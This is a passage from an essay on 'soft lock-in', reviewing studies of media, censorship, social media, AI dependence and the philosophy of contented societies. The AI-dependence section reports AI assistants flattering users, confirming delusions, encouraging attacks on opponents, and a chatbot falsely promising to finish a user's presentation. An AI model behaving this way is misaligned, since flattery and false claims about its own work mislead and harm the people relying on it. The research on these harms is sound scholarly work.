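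Western visitors seem to have had more influence than Western programmes. In 1972 East Germany made it easier for West Germans to visit, with simpler procedures for a zone of districts near the border. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) compares districts just inside this zone with districts just outside it, all of which could already receive West German television. Those inside received 13.5 per cent more visitors, had 25 per cent more days of protest in 1989, and gave the renamed communist party a 9.6 per cent lower share of the vote in 1990.

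It is surprising that so few extra visitors would make so much difference, and some other feature of the zone may have contributed. However, the two groups of districts had voted similarly in 1946 and had similar levels of protest in 1953. If the result is right, a short visit from a West German relative could have an effect that years of Western television had not.

### Students who didn't look for the news

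The media critic Neil Postman wrote that Huxley feared nobody would need to ban books because nobody would want to read them. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested a similar idea in China, whose government blocks many foreign websites. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and offered a random group of them 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing the censorship.

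Only 53 per cent of the students who were simply given the tool activated it, while 86 per cent of those who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated theirs within a week. Students who regularly used the tool spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news.

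Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. Newsletters about blocked news sites made little difference. Then the researchers offered $2.50 for each correct answer in four quizzes, which students could answer by visiting the front page of *The New York Times*' Chinese edition. Reading rose to 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments stopped, these students still read the site for 4.4 more minutes a week than students who had only the tool. They read more when it carried stories that Chinese outlets left out.

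Those few minutes were associated with large changes in opinion. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford University summary of the published study, the encouraged students reported 21.3 per cent less trust in the government and were 64 per cent more likely to plan to study abroad. They also expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, almost a percentage point less than other students expected.

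When the free subscription to the tool ended, 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew it, only slightly more than the 21 per cent of those who had received it without encouragement and almost never read foreign news. Many in both groups may have been paying for access to Google and YouTube. The participants were also mostly from an elite university, and about a quarter of the original sample had dropped out by the end. Students who said they planned to study abroad may not have gone.

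Still, the experiment shows that people can ignore political news without being content. Students who hadn't read foreign newspapers thought they would learn little from them, and many changed their minds after being encouraged to read them. A society could seem to have no demand for change because few people had seen an alternative, and temporary encouragement might reveal whether that was the reason. But such a society could stay that way for a long time. When one student learned about a censored event, a roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. In Chen and Yang's simulations, even if many more students were given the tool, most would remain uninformed without encouragement.

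### Television and the vote

Television reached some American cities more than ten years before others, partly because the Second World War stopped stations from being built and regulators froze new licences from 1948 to 1952. In *Television and Voter Turnout*, Gentzkow (2006) used these delays to estimate television's effect on voting. In midterm congressional elections, television reduced turnout by about 2 per cent for each decade after it arrived, which accounts for half of the total decline since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years was smaller and might have been due to chance.

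A loss of political knowledge explains this pattern better than contentment does. Television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which covered politics more, especially local races. In 1952, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress. Turnout in congressional elections also fell further where one television market contained many districts, presumably because stations had less time for each race. People who had lost interest in politics because they were content would have had as much reason to skip presidential elections as congressional ones.

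Norwegian television had the opposite effect. The state broadcaster reached different areas at different times in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly because of geography. Sørensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, found that state television quickly became a major source of political information, made people more interested in politics and modestly raised turnout. The countries differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that what people watch matters more than how much they watch.

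Italy offers a purer test of entertainment, because the commercial network Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi created it in the early 1980s by buying up local stations, and it could reach about half the population by 1985 and nearly everyone by 1991. Light entertainment and films filled 90 per cent of its airtime. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared towns that got a good signal before 1985 with otherwise similar towns that got one later. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did about 1 percentage point better in the towns that had received Mediaset early, an advantage that lasted for five elections.

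The effect was close to 10 points among people who first received the channels before age 10 or after 55, the groups that watched most. Those who received them as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults, were less interested in politics and less likely to belong to voluntary associations. The older viewers seem to have become attached to Mediaset and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi.

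Entertainment thus appears to have weakened some of the skills and habits that Tocqueville thought citizens needed, but it didn't make people loyal to the existing order. Berlusconi presented himself as an outsider after corruption scandals had destroyed the old governing parties. When his party's advantage in the early Mediaset towns disappeared in 2013, those towns gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party. People who know less about politics may be easier to win over but no more likely to stay loyal. Still, the early advantage went to Berlusconi, who owned the channels, which is a reason to ask who would own the AI systems that entertain people.

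### When nobody has to sit through the news

American viewers in the 1960s often saw the news because every channel showed it at dinnertime. Prior (2005), in *News vs. Entertainment*, argued that cable television and the internet ended this unplanned learning. People who like news can now follow it all day, while people who prefer sitcoms can avoid it. Average knowledge might stay the same even as the gap between the two groups grows.

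Prior asked 2,358 Americans to choose their favourites from ten kinds of programme. Only 5 per cent put news first, and half left it out of their top four without saying they disliked it. He tested their political knowledge and interviewed most of them again a year later. Among people with neither cable nor home internet access, a preference for entertainment made almost no difference to how much they learned. Among people with both, those who preferred entertainment knew less about politics. The preference was also a better predictor of whether people in this group voted.

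The same thing doesn't seem to have happened everywhere. *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* (Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, 2021) examined election surveys from 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015, when the share of people using the internet daily rose from 7 per cent to more than 80 per cent. In most countries, gaps in political knowledge didn't grow. People still use a limited number of channels, and friends and acquaintances show them news on social media. This counts against the idea that unlimited choice must divide citizens into those who are informed about politics and those who are only entertained, but the surveys end before video apps that choose a stream of clips for each viewer became popular. Such an app, or an AI companion that never raises politics, could remove much of the news that people still come across by accident.

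### More television, happier viewers

People who watch more television tend to be less happy, which has led some researchers to treat heavy viewing as a failure of self-control. Chadi and Hoffmann, in *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), found that the link may exist because unhappy people watch more. In 1988, West German commercial channels began using a few spare frequencies on public transmitters, which let people in part of North Rhine-Westphalia receive them with an ordinary aerial, while most other West Germans could not.

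People who gained the strongest signal watched about 1.6 hours more a week, time they mostly took from housework. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points relative to people elsewhere, on a 0-to-10 scale, and their health didn't get worse. Chadi and Hoffmann attribute the gain to the extra viewing, which implies about 0.18 points for each extra hour a week. For comparison, they say losing a job lowers life satisfaction by 0.5 to 1 point.

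That seems too large an effect for an hour of television. People in the study already watched about 20 hours a week, and the new programmes may have made those hours more enjoyable too. If so, dividing the whole gain by the extra hours exaggerates the benefit of each one. Chadi and Hoffmann doubt that more choice by itself makes people happier. They found no additional gain where viewers received two new channels instead of one, though few people in their data lived in such places. Commercial television still seems to have made people happier. The study measured health and happiness, so it can't show whether these viewers became less political.

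### Paying people to leave Facebook

Social media has a different mix of effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent watching television alone and some with friends and family. Their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations and their political polarisation by 0.16, while their well-being rose by 0.09. Weeks later, they were still using Facebook less than the comparison group.

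A much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election confirmed only part of this. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and many colleagues (2024) studied about 20,000 Facebook users and more than 15,000 Instagram users. They paid some to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on polarisation or turnout. Leaving Facebook reduced overall political participation, but mostly online, as one would expect of people who used to post about politics there. It had no significant effect on the main measure of knowledge, although people probably knew less about general news. A later analysis of the same experiment found that emotional well-being improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram.

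Experiments in other countries have produced more consistent results on knowledge and well-being than on polarisation. Kevin Arceneaux and colleagues (2024) had people leave Facebook before the 2022 French presidential election, and found that using it increased political knowledge but reduced well-being. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Ašimović and colleagues (2021) also found that people who left Facebook felt better and knew less about the news. But those people came to view other ethnic groups less favourably, particularly if they lived among their own group and had met others mostly online.

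Facebook thus seems to make people slightly better informed and slightly less happy, whereas entertainment television made West Germans happier and Italian children less interested in politics as adults. To keep a public comfortable but passive, entertainment would need to be more like that television than like Facebook. The comparison is rough because people who leave Facebook spend the time on something else. Those who left in 2018 watched more television, and Chadi and Hoffmann suggest that social media may lower well-being partly by taking time from television.

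Heavy use also doesn't prove that people are satisfied. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Many used TikTok because everyone else did, and wished that the whole group could leave.

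Like the Finnish basic income experiment, these studies involved scattered individuals, so they can't show how politics changed when whole countries joined a platform, or how it would change if they left.

### Does anger hold attention better than comfort?

Companies that sell advertising want people to keep looking at their screens, and people will look at things that upset them. William Brady and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking system showed users with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The ranked posts expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts the system selected.

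Other companies may find that politics drives customers away. During the 2020 election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users saw more political posts than people who kept the usual ranking, and spent much less time on the platforms. So companies competing for attention can favour either outrage or distraction, depending on which holds people longest. Neither result supports the idea that this competition will reliably produce a calm public.

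Social media can also help people protest. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova (2020) studied protests in Russia after the disputed 2011 election. VK, a Russian social network founded by a student in St Petersburg, had spread earlier in cities that happened to send more students to his university around the time he studied there. Using this chance variation, they estimated that 10 per cent more VK users in a city made a protest 4.6 per cent more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 per cent.

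VK also increased support for the government. Enikolopov and colleagues concluded that VK had encouraged protest by helping people coordinate, not by spreading criticism. In terms of the earlier decision rule, it made protesting easier without adding to people's grievances. A government could therefore become more popular and still face larger demonstrations, since even a small minority can hold a large demonstration if it can organise.

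Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) studied the spread of 3G networks using surveys from 116 countries. Better mobile internet access lowered people's approval of their government and made them more aware of corruption, but only where the government didn't censor the internet. A ruler who wants calm therefore has a reason to allow entertainment and block political content, as China does, according to Kern and Hainmueller.

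But people can be outraged and still lack the capacity to change institutions. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that movements used to have to build organisations before they could hold a large march, and doing so taught them to make decisions together. A movement that uses social media to fill a square in a few days may have no one who can negotiate and no agreed next step. Her evidence comes mainly from case studies, and some quick movements do succeed. If she is right, though, people could be angry online for years while their ability to change institutions declined. This would meet the capacity condition for soft lock-in but not the condition that provision lowers demand.

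Like welfare benefits, entertainment is hard for a government to take away. When East German officials ordered the removal of a satellite dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, so many residents protested that local party officials took their side. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got tools to evade the block and then used them to visit other forbidden sites, such as Twitter, for the first time, according to research cited by Chen and Yang. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Within days, young people who were already angry about corruption began protesting. Police killed 19 protesters on the first day, and the prime minister resigned on the next.

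## Are people who use AI becoming more dependent or less willing to object?

Governments find it hard to take entertainment away from people, and AI assistants may be even harder to give up, because people also use them for advice, company and help with work. This dependence would contribute to soft lock-in if it made people less able to reason, write or decide for themselves, since that would reduce their capacity for change. It wouldn't necessarily reduce their demand for change, because people can rely on an AI assistant and still protest against the company that made it.

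### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They rated this potential as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many parts of life.

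Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could badly distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. There were also signs of actual harm: users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote, then regretted it and said "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people tell an AI that they regret following its advice.

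In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false. People can't give an assistant a lower rating for a harm they haven't noticed, so training an AI on such ratings may make the problem worse.

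The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why. People may have become more willing to confide in AI, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

The AI served these users badly, but they weren't passive, and little of this looks like contentment. In some of the severe conversations, the AI agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were plotting against the user, or encouraged plans to attack an opponent. It also told users to leave or block a partner, although van Nuenen found that AI models recommended leaving less often than human advisers did.

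Other users seemed closer to dependent, such as those who asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the people who relied heavily on the AI seemed to have no other support left, so isolation may have caused some of them to become dependent, rather than the other way around.

### Wanting more and liking it less

Randomised trials can separate cause from effect more easily. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the AI's internal workings so that some people got a warm version that tried to build a relationship, while others got a cold, formal one. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, and only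 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. But people with a warm AI felt sadder when their conversations ended, and finished the month with a stronger wish for future AI companionship.

Overall, 23 per cent of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. Some of these participants used the cold versions, and the researchers estimate that warmth produced one extra case for every 23 people. A month with a warm AI had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. If this is typical, AI companions are a poor way to keep people content, but people might still resist losing them.

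Heavier use may have worse effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, after accounting for their starting levels. However, participants chose how long to spend, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and average use was only about five minutes a day.

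### Flattery makes people surer of themselves

AI models often take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their AI more than the other group did, and were keener to use it again.

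An earlier version of the paper (2025) suggests that this was because the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In another of the experiments, flattery had much the same effect whether people were told that a human or an AI had written it.

Flattery made these people more stubborn, which is nearly the opposite of docile. If it has the same effect in politics, citizens might be quicker to contest official decisions they dislike. It could still weaken organised opposition, because unions and parties need members who can admit mistakes and make up after a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

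### Do people lose skills?

In several experiments, people who had used AI did worse once they had to manage without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave Americans a series of fraction problems and let about half the participants use an AI assistant, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of these last problems, compared with 77 per cent for the rest. They also skipped slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance.

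How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the AI. People chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in motivation, although they had scored about the same on an initial test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where learning depended more on how much people still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

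These experiments were short, and participants in Liu's faced no penalty for a wrong answer. Doctors have much stronger reasons to keep their skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found such growths was 28.4 per cent before they began using it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect this rate, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly, although it should have if the doctors had become less skilled.

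Nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but cover few people, while data on everyday AI use cover many people but don't show what they learn.

Losing a skill also doesn't necessarily make people less powerful, as Sharma and colleagues point out. None of these studies tested the skills that matter for soft lock-in, which are the ones people need to change institutions, such as running a meeting or judging whether an official report is honest.

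### Testing whether AI supports human agency

The difference between asking for answers and asking for hints suggests that much depends on how AI systems respond. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on how well they support human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting on the world. The benchmark contains 3,000 simulated requests that test six behaviours:

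- asking a question when the user has left out something important
- helping a user follow an unusual value instead of steering them towards a conventional one
- correcting a false claim even if the user hasn't asked about it
- leaving major life decisions to the user
- helping a student think instead of handing over the answer
- declining to become the user's romantic partner or, say, their financial adviser

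Another AI model marks each response out of 10, deducting points for specified faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a puzzling result but doesn't want to be told the explanation. One Claude model asked guiding questions and scored 10, while an older one explained the result and scored 0.

The models gave low to moderate support, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values. In those tests, the user might have to choose between money and something arbitrary they care about, such as palindromes. Steering the user towards the money is probably harmless, but steering people away from unusual political ideas would matter more, since most reforms begin with a few people who hold such ideas.

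Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people will disagree about which behaviours support agency. For example, an experienced user may rather get a quick answer than a clarifying question. The benchmark tests only what models write, so a high score doesn't prove that their users become more capable.

### People who feel more capable

Many regular users feel that AI has given them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. The team, which included Google employees, collected diaries, interviewed participants and watched them at home and at work. Participants kept using AI largely because of this sense of control, even when the chatbots made serious mistakes. Rhonda (a pseudonym), a business owner, had to write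 her investor presentation at the last minute because the chatbot had falsely promised to do it. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

Other participants credited AI with helping them leave an unfaithful boyfriend, get a manager fired or question the specialists treating an autistic son. In Hirschman's terms, AI seems to have encouraged them to use exit and voice. This is evidence against the idea that AI assistants make people passive, but it is self-reported, and someone who feels more capable may be less capable without the AI. The study also recruited people who already used chatbots daily, so it would have missed anyone who tried them and gave up.

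The gains were also mostly private. Participants reported fewer gains in their ability to deal with large systems and institutions than in areas such as work, thinking and relationships. Many worried about job losses, loneliness or human extinction, but they didn't plan to change how they used AI. A German participant who felt powerless over AI's effects on society said, "I can't stop it." Tocqueville similarly feared that people would manage their private lives energetically but leave public affairs to others.

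### Would people rather have an AI than a politician?

Some surveys suggest that many people would hand part of government to AI. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. In Europe, 51 per cent of respondents supported the idea, as did 75 per cent in China, but 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. The support may reflect contempt for politicians more than trust in AI, and people can easily imagine an algorithm without faults. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, most Americans said AI should have no role in deciding how to govern the country.

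Voters have shown little enthusiasm for AI candidates. In 2024 a British businessman stood for parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. The same year, a man in Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised to let a chatbot make his decisions as mayor received 327 of about 11,000 votes.

AI has entered government because politicians and officials chose to use it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only after the vote that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and revise its laws. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that year that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT.

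Albania went furthest, at least in name, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, made an AI system called Diella the minister responsible for public procurement in September 2025. He promised that this would end corruption in government contracts. Three months later, the head of the state agency that developed Diella was under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders, which suggests that the people who run such a system still need oversight.

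These cases show that AI can take over some of the work of governing without the public becoming passive first. Swedes and Albanians complained loudly. The people of Porto Alegre had no chance to object until after the law passed, because nobody had told them that an AI wrote it.

### Opposition to AI

Americans aren't indifferent to AI. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

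Some people have acted on such views. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. In 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies. The most effective opposition may be local campaigns against the data centres that AI needs. The research project Data Center Watch estimates that they blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a proposed data centre after angry public meetings. Residents of Augusta Township, Michigan, collected enough signatures to force a referendum on rezoning land for another data centre. But many of these campaigners care mainly about water, noise and electricity bills, and might have opposed other industrial projects just as strongly.

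Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that forecasts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI add up to a collapse. In both, he says, each loss makes the next more likely and nothing counteracts this. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

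Jedlička gives several reasons to expect resistance. People act on what they believe a technology will do, just as bank customers who fear a collapse withdraw their money and cause one. Movements can turn shared fears into organised action, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812. People who feel a freedom is under threat often try to win it back, so an AI that acts like a guardian could provoke rebellion. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

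His term "social singularity" means an upheaval that people cause because they expect extremely advanced AI, perhaps before such AI exists. The upheaval could redirect or even stop AI development, in which case warnings about disempowerment would help prevent disempowerment.

Any forecast in which the public just watches can fairly be criticized for leaving out resistance, but resistance can fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička accepts that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently.

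### Would opposition survive abundance?

Jedlička expects anti-AI movements to grow unless governments help the people who lose out, for example through redistribution or protected jobs. Soft lock-in concerns the case where governments help them very well. He also thinks the European Union's social protections may let it absorb job losses with less conflict. On that reasoning, opposition to AI might fade soonest in the countries that treat displaced workers best.

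Today's opponents of AI have experienced little of what it might provide. They may fear for their wages or resent their electricity bills, but many of these complaints would disappear if AI later gave everyone a good income, cheap energy and much better medicine. Barnett warns that people would also then have more to lose by restraining it. Beacock's participants already set aside serious worries about AI because they found it useful.

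However, some objections have little to do with money. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A higher income wouldn't make that fear unreasonable, and it wouldn't satisfy the workers in Jacobs's survey who mainly wanted purpose, companionship or status. People who lived on AI income might also campaign to protect it, as American pensioners do to protect theirs.

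Neither side can yet prove its case, because nobody has observed a society that AI keeps in comfort. The polls and protests show that people object to AI, but most of those people still need to work for a living. The experiments on dependence lasted a month at most and measured outcomes such as skill, mood and attachment, not whether people later joined a union or signed a petition.

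## Is it a loss if everyone is content?

Suppose opposition does fade, and most people come to like living under AI systems that supply whatever they ask for. Evidence about voting and protest can't settle whether that would be bad, because the people concerned would say that nothing was wrong. Someone who thinks soft lock-in would be a catastrophe could argue as follows:

1. The members of the society are content.
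2. What they received shaped their contentment, so it is poor evidence that they live in a good society.
3. Better arrangements are possible.
4. Nobody can reach those arrangements any more.

A contented society can have permanently lost something of great value, as in Ord's category of desired dystopia, only if people can lose something important without missing it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible.

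### Three theories of a good life

In philosophy, well-being is what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory. They disagree about someone like Maria, an imaginary citizen who has never needed to work. She enjoys her friends and her garden, and she votes in every election because she wants a say in how the country is run, but the AI systems that run it ignore the results.

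- **Hedonism** holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Maria's life is going very well, and learning the truth about her vote would probably make it worse.
- **Desire theories** hold that a life goes well if the person gets what they want, whether or not they know it. Maria wants a say and doesn't have one, so she is worse off than she thinks. If she had never cared about politics, she would have lost nothing.
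- **Objective-list theories** hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Maria has friends but doesn't know how her country works. If taking part in government is on the list, she lacks that too, even if she doesn't care.

The gap between the last two can shrink. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, some theories count the attitudes a person would have under ideal conditions. A desire theorist of this kind would ask what Maria would want if she knew the facts and understood the alternatives.

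A well-known objection to simple hedonism involves a choice between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as you like. If only the amount of pleasure matters, some length of oyster life must be better. Many people reject this conclusion, although some hedonists accept it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that pleasures also differ in quality, and that the best judges are people who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared.

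After a century of soft lock-in, Maria's country would have no such judges, because nobody there would have experienced self-government. Today's democracies have plenty, but most citizens stay at home when they could attend council meetings or join a party, which is evidence against ranking political activity above other pleasures. Perhaps they value being able to take part more than they enjoy doing it. Even if political activity belongs on the objective list, Maria still has her friends, her health and her garden. Theories of well-being give some reason to think she has lost something, but they don't show that the loss is catastrophic.

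### Would you plug in?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. You would float in a tank, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, and Nozick concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the best explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay the same. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this idea by asking people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave it for a different life in reality. If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have left, but about half chose to stay. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, suggests that risk aversion may also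 influence such choices.

That weakens Nozick's argument but doesn't refute it, since about half were willing to give up a familiar life for a real one. People who stayed may also have wanted to keep their friends, which isn't a bias. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses another reply, the "expertise objection", which questions whether untrained people's answers should count against those of philosophers. But philosophers have familiar lives too, so they could have the same bias.

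Soft lock-in is not much like Nozick's experience machine, because Maria's friends and garden are real and her only illusion is that her vote counts. If the government told everyone that elections had no effect, and people still didn't mind, his argument would give no reason to object.

Status quo bias is a bigger problem for defenders of the contented society. If people tend to keep whatever life they have, Maria's neighbours might turn down a better system as readily as a worse one, so their refusal would be weak evidence that they already had the best one.

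### The fox who never looked up

The second premise depends on whether satisfaction still counts when circumstances have shaped what people want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, yet a utilitarian who cares only about satisfying wants would see no loss in keeping them from him. Elster adds that if preferences adapt without limit, people will be satisfied whatever we do, so we can't use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

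LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster's fox unconsciously adjusts his desires to escape the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. That fits a citizen who tried to change the housing rules, failed, and decided that politics was a waste of time, but not Maria's neighbours, who are so well provided for that they never thought of trying.

The premise therefore needs a broader principle, such as that any preference produced by a person's surroundings is suspect. But that would make nearly every preference suspect. Most Swedes who value democracy grew up in one, as did most people who find soft lock-in appalling, so their preferences would be discounted too.

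A better test might be whether people would keep a preference after learning how they came to have it and trying the alternatives. In Chen and Yang's experiment, many Beijing students' indifference to foreign news failed this test. But trying something can create a taste for it. A villager who moves to a city and comes to prefer it may have discovered what she really wanted, or she may just have adapted again.

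Neither she nor I can be sure, on this evidence, which of her two preferences is the real one. If people's contentment has been shaped, that is a reason to look for other evidence about how well they are living, but it doesn't show that they are living badly.

### A kind master is still a master

The fourth premise is true of soft lock-in by definition. The question is whether losing the ability to change things is bad if nobody wants to use it.

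Philip Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that there can be a loss even if everyone is content, because freedom requires more than being left alone. He builds on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's objection that if freedom meant getting what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin thought that every option must be open, including those a person has no wish to take. Pettit adds that no one else may have the power to close an option at will. A Roman slave with a kindly master may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, and says in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that people can suffer it without knowing.

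The obvious reply is that a power nobody misuses harms nobody. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit worries about what might have happened instead of how people are actually treated. Pettit answers by distinguishing the mere risk that somebody might one day gain power over you from the case where somebody already has it, which is a fact about your present situation, however unlikely they are to use that power.

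This answer shows that the power is real, but a hedonist can accept that and still ask what Maria has lost. Pettit and the hedonist disagree about whether a person's standing matters apart from how her life goes, and no further fact about Maria would settle that disagreement.

Other philosophers think the danger depends on how likely interference is. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that the ordinary idea of freedom as non-interference already supports Pettit's judgements, since a slave is always likely to face more interference than a free person. On this view, permanence matters a great deal because the risk accumulates. If those in control have a one in a thousand chance of turning cruel each year, the chance that they do so within a century is about 10 per cent, and people who can't remove them face that risk for as long as the arrangement lasts.

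In *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Goldwater (2020) argues that a prison wall interferes with a prisoner even while he sits still. If it interfered only when he tried to get past it, he could make himself freer by moving less. By the same reasoning, AI systems that would block any housing reform already restrict Maria's neighbours, even though nobody has proposed one.

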